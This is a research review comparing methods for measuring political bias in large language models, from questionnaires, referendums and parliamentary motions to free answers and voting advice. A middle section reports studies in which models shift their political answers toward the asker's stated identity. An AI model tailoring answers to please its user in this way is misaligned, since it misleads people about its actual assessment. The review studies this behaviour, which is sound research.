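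Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but are more cautious about proposals with drawbacks. However, many Smartvote questions are also concrete. One proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models were also shown the arguments against it, whereas the referendum summaries left out opposing arguments.

Grok 4.20 approved only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large only 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, but label bias is at least as plausible, because an aversion to change shouldn't depend so much on the language of the booklet. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

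Memorised results could also have moved the models towards the centre. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9% of the referendums. A model that has memorised the results will agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after a model's release, but this check included only eight votes each for Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A.

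*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* gave models only the part that calls for action from 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models voted most like left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least like the far right, so concrete proposals don't always produce centrist votes. These models were older and mostly small, which may explain the difference from Barmettler's result. Agreement rates also depend on how often each party votes yes, since a model that approves nearly every motion will agree most with the parties that approve the most.

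The same study then named a party as the motion's sponsor. Most models were less likely to support a motion when the sponsor was a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini was much less likely to in all three countries. Smartvote's questions don't name a sponsor, so neither Questionnaire Modeling nor the direct questionnaire would detect this effect, although people who discuss politics with a chatbot often mention parties.

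Language is another source of disagreement between measures. In the referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on 50%. Haller and colleagues suggest that their method may be stable enough to compare languages, but they have not tested this.

### How the apparent asker changes the answers

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Political Compass and two sets of Pew questions, and added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table gives the share of the 500 most partisan Pew questions on which a model's answer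 was closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

| Stated identity of the asker | Closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure with no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points. It shifted answers to the right about eight times as far as the progressive sentence shifted them to the left, measured by the distance between answer distributions.

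Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models assume the asker is left-leaning when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. On 30 highly partisan questions, they said 75% of the time that the unidentified asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer, compared with 87% for a declared progressive.

Some of their own results count against this as a full explanation. An asker described as a student doing homework got nearly the same answers as an unidentified one, and a retiree or an "ordinary American" got answers only slightly further right. So the default leaning doesn't seem to depend much on the models assuming that the asker is an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80.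 But those models had the most room to move right, and with six models the correlation just misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

In Questionnaire Modeling, the political views appear in the assistant's own earlier replies, and the user is an anonymous person with a questionnaire. An instruction-tuned model might continue the same views to stay consistent, or treat the conversation as a role to play. It might also infer that the user is content with these answers, because the user has moved on to the next question sixty times without objecting. Each of these would move the prediction towards the respondent's answers, and the score can't distinguish between them. A base model has no user to please and may just continue the pattern.

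Averaging over respondents doesn't remove these influences. If the questionnaire format suggests a left-leaning pollster, it does so in every prompt, so the average keeps the whole effect. Influences that differ between respondents can partly cancel, but only if they occur in the right proportions.

A lopsided response of the kind that Törnberg and Schimmel found need not upset the average. Under the simple mixture of a default $d$ and the respondent's answer, with weight $w$ on the answer, a yes respondent raises the prediction by $w(1-d)$ and a no respondent lowers it by $wd$. The ratio of the two shifts is

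$$\frac{wd}{w(1-d)} = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

which equals 8 when the default is 89%. A model can therefore respond eight times as strongly in one direction while giving everyone's views the same weight, simply because it starts near one end. The comparison is loose, since Törnberg and Schimmel measured distances rather than probabilities of "yes".

The average does give the wrong result if the model weights some people's views more than others'. Suppose its default on a liberal statement is 70%, and the population is evenly split between liberals who say yes and conservatives who say no. If the model gives liberals' answers a weight of 0.2 and conservatives' answers a weight of 0.8, it predicts 76% for liberals and 14% for conservatives. These average 45%, for a bias score of −5. The model would look slightly conservative, although its own answer leans liberal by 20 points.

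Adding a sentence about the asker to the Questionnaire Modeling prompt would show how much the asker's identity affects the score. If the sixty answers outweigh that sentence, the score should hardly change whether the asker is described as a conservative, as a progressive or not at all. No one appears to have run this test. Törnberg and Schimmel did not include a person's earlier answers in any of their prompts.

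### Free answers

*Only a Little to the Left* lets models answer in their own words. It gives eleven models 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, each in 30 versions. Some versions express the opposite political position. A classifier labels each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, the study subtracts the share of replies that disagree from the share that agree. It then takes half the difference between the two results, much like the liberal lean calculated earlier from the Swiss scores. The final score runs from −1 for consistently left-wing replies to +1 for consistently right-wing ones.

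GPT-3.5 leans left on this measure, votes centre-left on the parliamentary motions, and has a mostly liberal bias in Questionnaire Modeling. This is the best evidence that the methods can agree, but it comes from one old model. The agreement is also weaker on economic questions, where a model that leans left overall can still readily accept statements from either side. In the Swiss study, GPT-3.5 overestimated support for both redistribution and the free market. Similarly, in its free answers it agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and also that government should do more to provide for everyone.

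Lerner and Yvon also included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in their study of how well models predict parties' texts. Their results do not clearly show the liberal shift after tuning that appears in the Swiss scores. But ease of prediction can reflect how familiar a party's language is to the model, so the two measures could differ without either being wrong.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of replies from 24 models on 30 political topics, collecting 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, and they perceived less slant when a model was asked to be neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of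 Business, people saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

This measure captures tone, emphasis and choice of arguments, which a probability of "yes" can't. But it depends on the readers. A reply can seem slanted because it omits a popular argument or because the reader dislikes an accurate one, and readers in another country might judge the same text differently.

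### Does any of this predict ordinary use?

Haller and colleagues accept Röttger and colleagues' objection that few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. They write that a full evaluation should use several kinds of probe, and that a bias found with one may not appear in other uses of the model.

Evidence from outside politics suggests that the worry is justified. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open-weight models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality with the probabilities they gave to ready-made replies to real users' requests. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked each reply to particular values and traits. Two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the replies was only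 about 0.3. People's questionnaire results did help predict which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from different demographic groups. The models' questionnaire answers varied across groups much as real people's do, but the probabilities they assigned to the replies did not. If the same held for politics, a model could predict each politician's questionnaire answers accurately and still write much the same speech for all of them. But the replies were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show what the models would have written themselves.

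Studies of practical political tasks give mixed results. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, five of six chatbots produced text closest to the positions of Sweden's Social Democrats, while Grok's text was equally close to those of the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. This fits a centre-left leaning, but the Social Democrats are Sweden's largest party, so the models may have been reproducing the best-known positions.

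Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models answer questionnaires and label news articles. Nearly all the models scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass, yet they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a left-wing reader might be expected to label them as right-leaning.

Voting advice resembles Questionnaire Modeling more closely, because the model receives one person's views and draws a conclusion from them. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the positions of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, while a formula that matched voters to parties using experts' ratings recommended it to about 20%. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke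 to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula.

A general left-wing stance would not produce errors in this direction. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with other parties on the right, so Gemini usually identified the correct side of politics but chose the wrong party. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be more prominent in the training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. A bias score can hide the same kind of error, in which a model misjudges what goes with a set of views without favouring any of those views.

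*Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested chatbots' own political answers and their voting advice in Denmark. The chatbots placed themselves at or left of the centre in a Danish candidate test. When they advised fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers, they recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never gave the Conservatives or the centre-right Venstre as a first choice. The chatbots' own position would not have predicted this pattern.

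*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has models predict how members of the European Parliament voted, and infers a left-to-centrist bias from higher accuracy for left-wing and centrist groups. But groups whose members vote the same way are easier to predict whatever the model's leaning, so a gap in accuracy is weaker evidence of a stance than errors that consistently favour one side. The Swiss data would allow both the accuracy and the direction of the errors to be calculated for each party.

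No published study appears to have tested whether Questionnaire Modeling scores predict what models do in ordinary use. Such a study would compute bias scores for many models, collect their replies to realistic requests on the same issues, and correlate the two. The number of models it needs depends on how noisy the measures are, because noise lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

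Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of the variation between models that would remain if the researcher repeated the measurement with new wordings. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.4, and the study would need about 47 models for an 80% chance of a significant result. Averaging over enough wordings to raise both reliabilities to 0.9 would reduce that to about 13 models.
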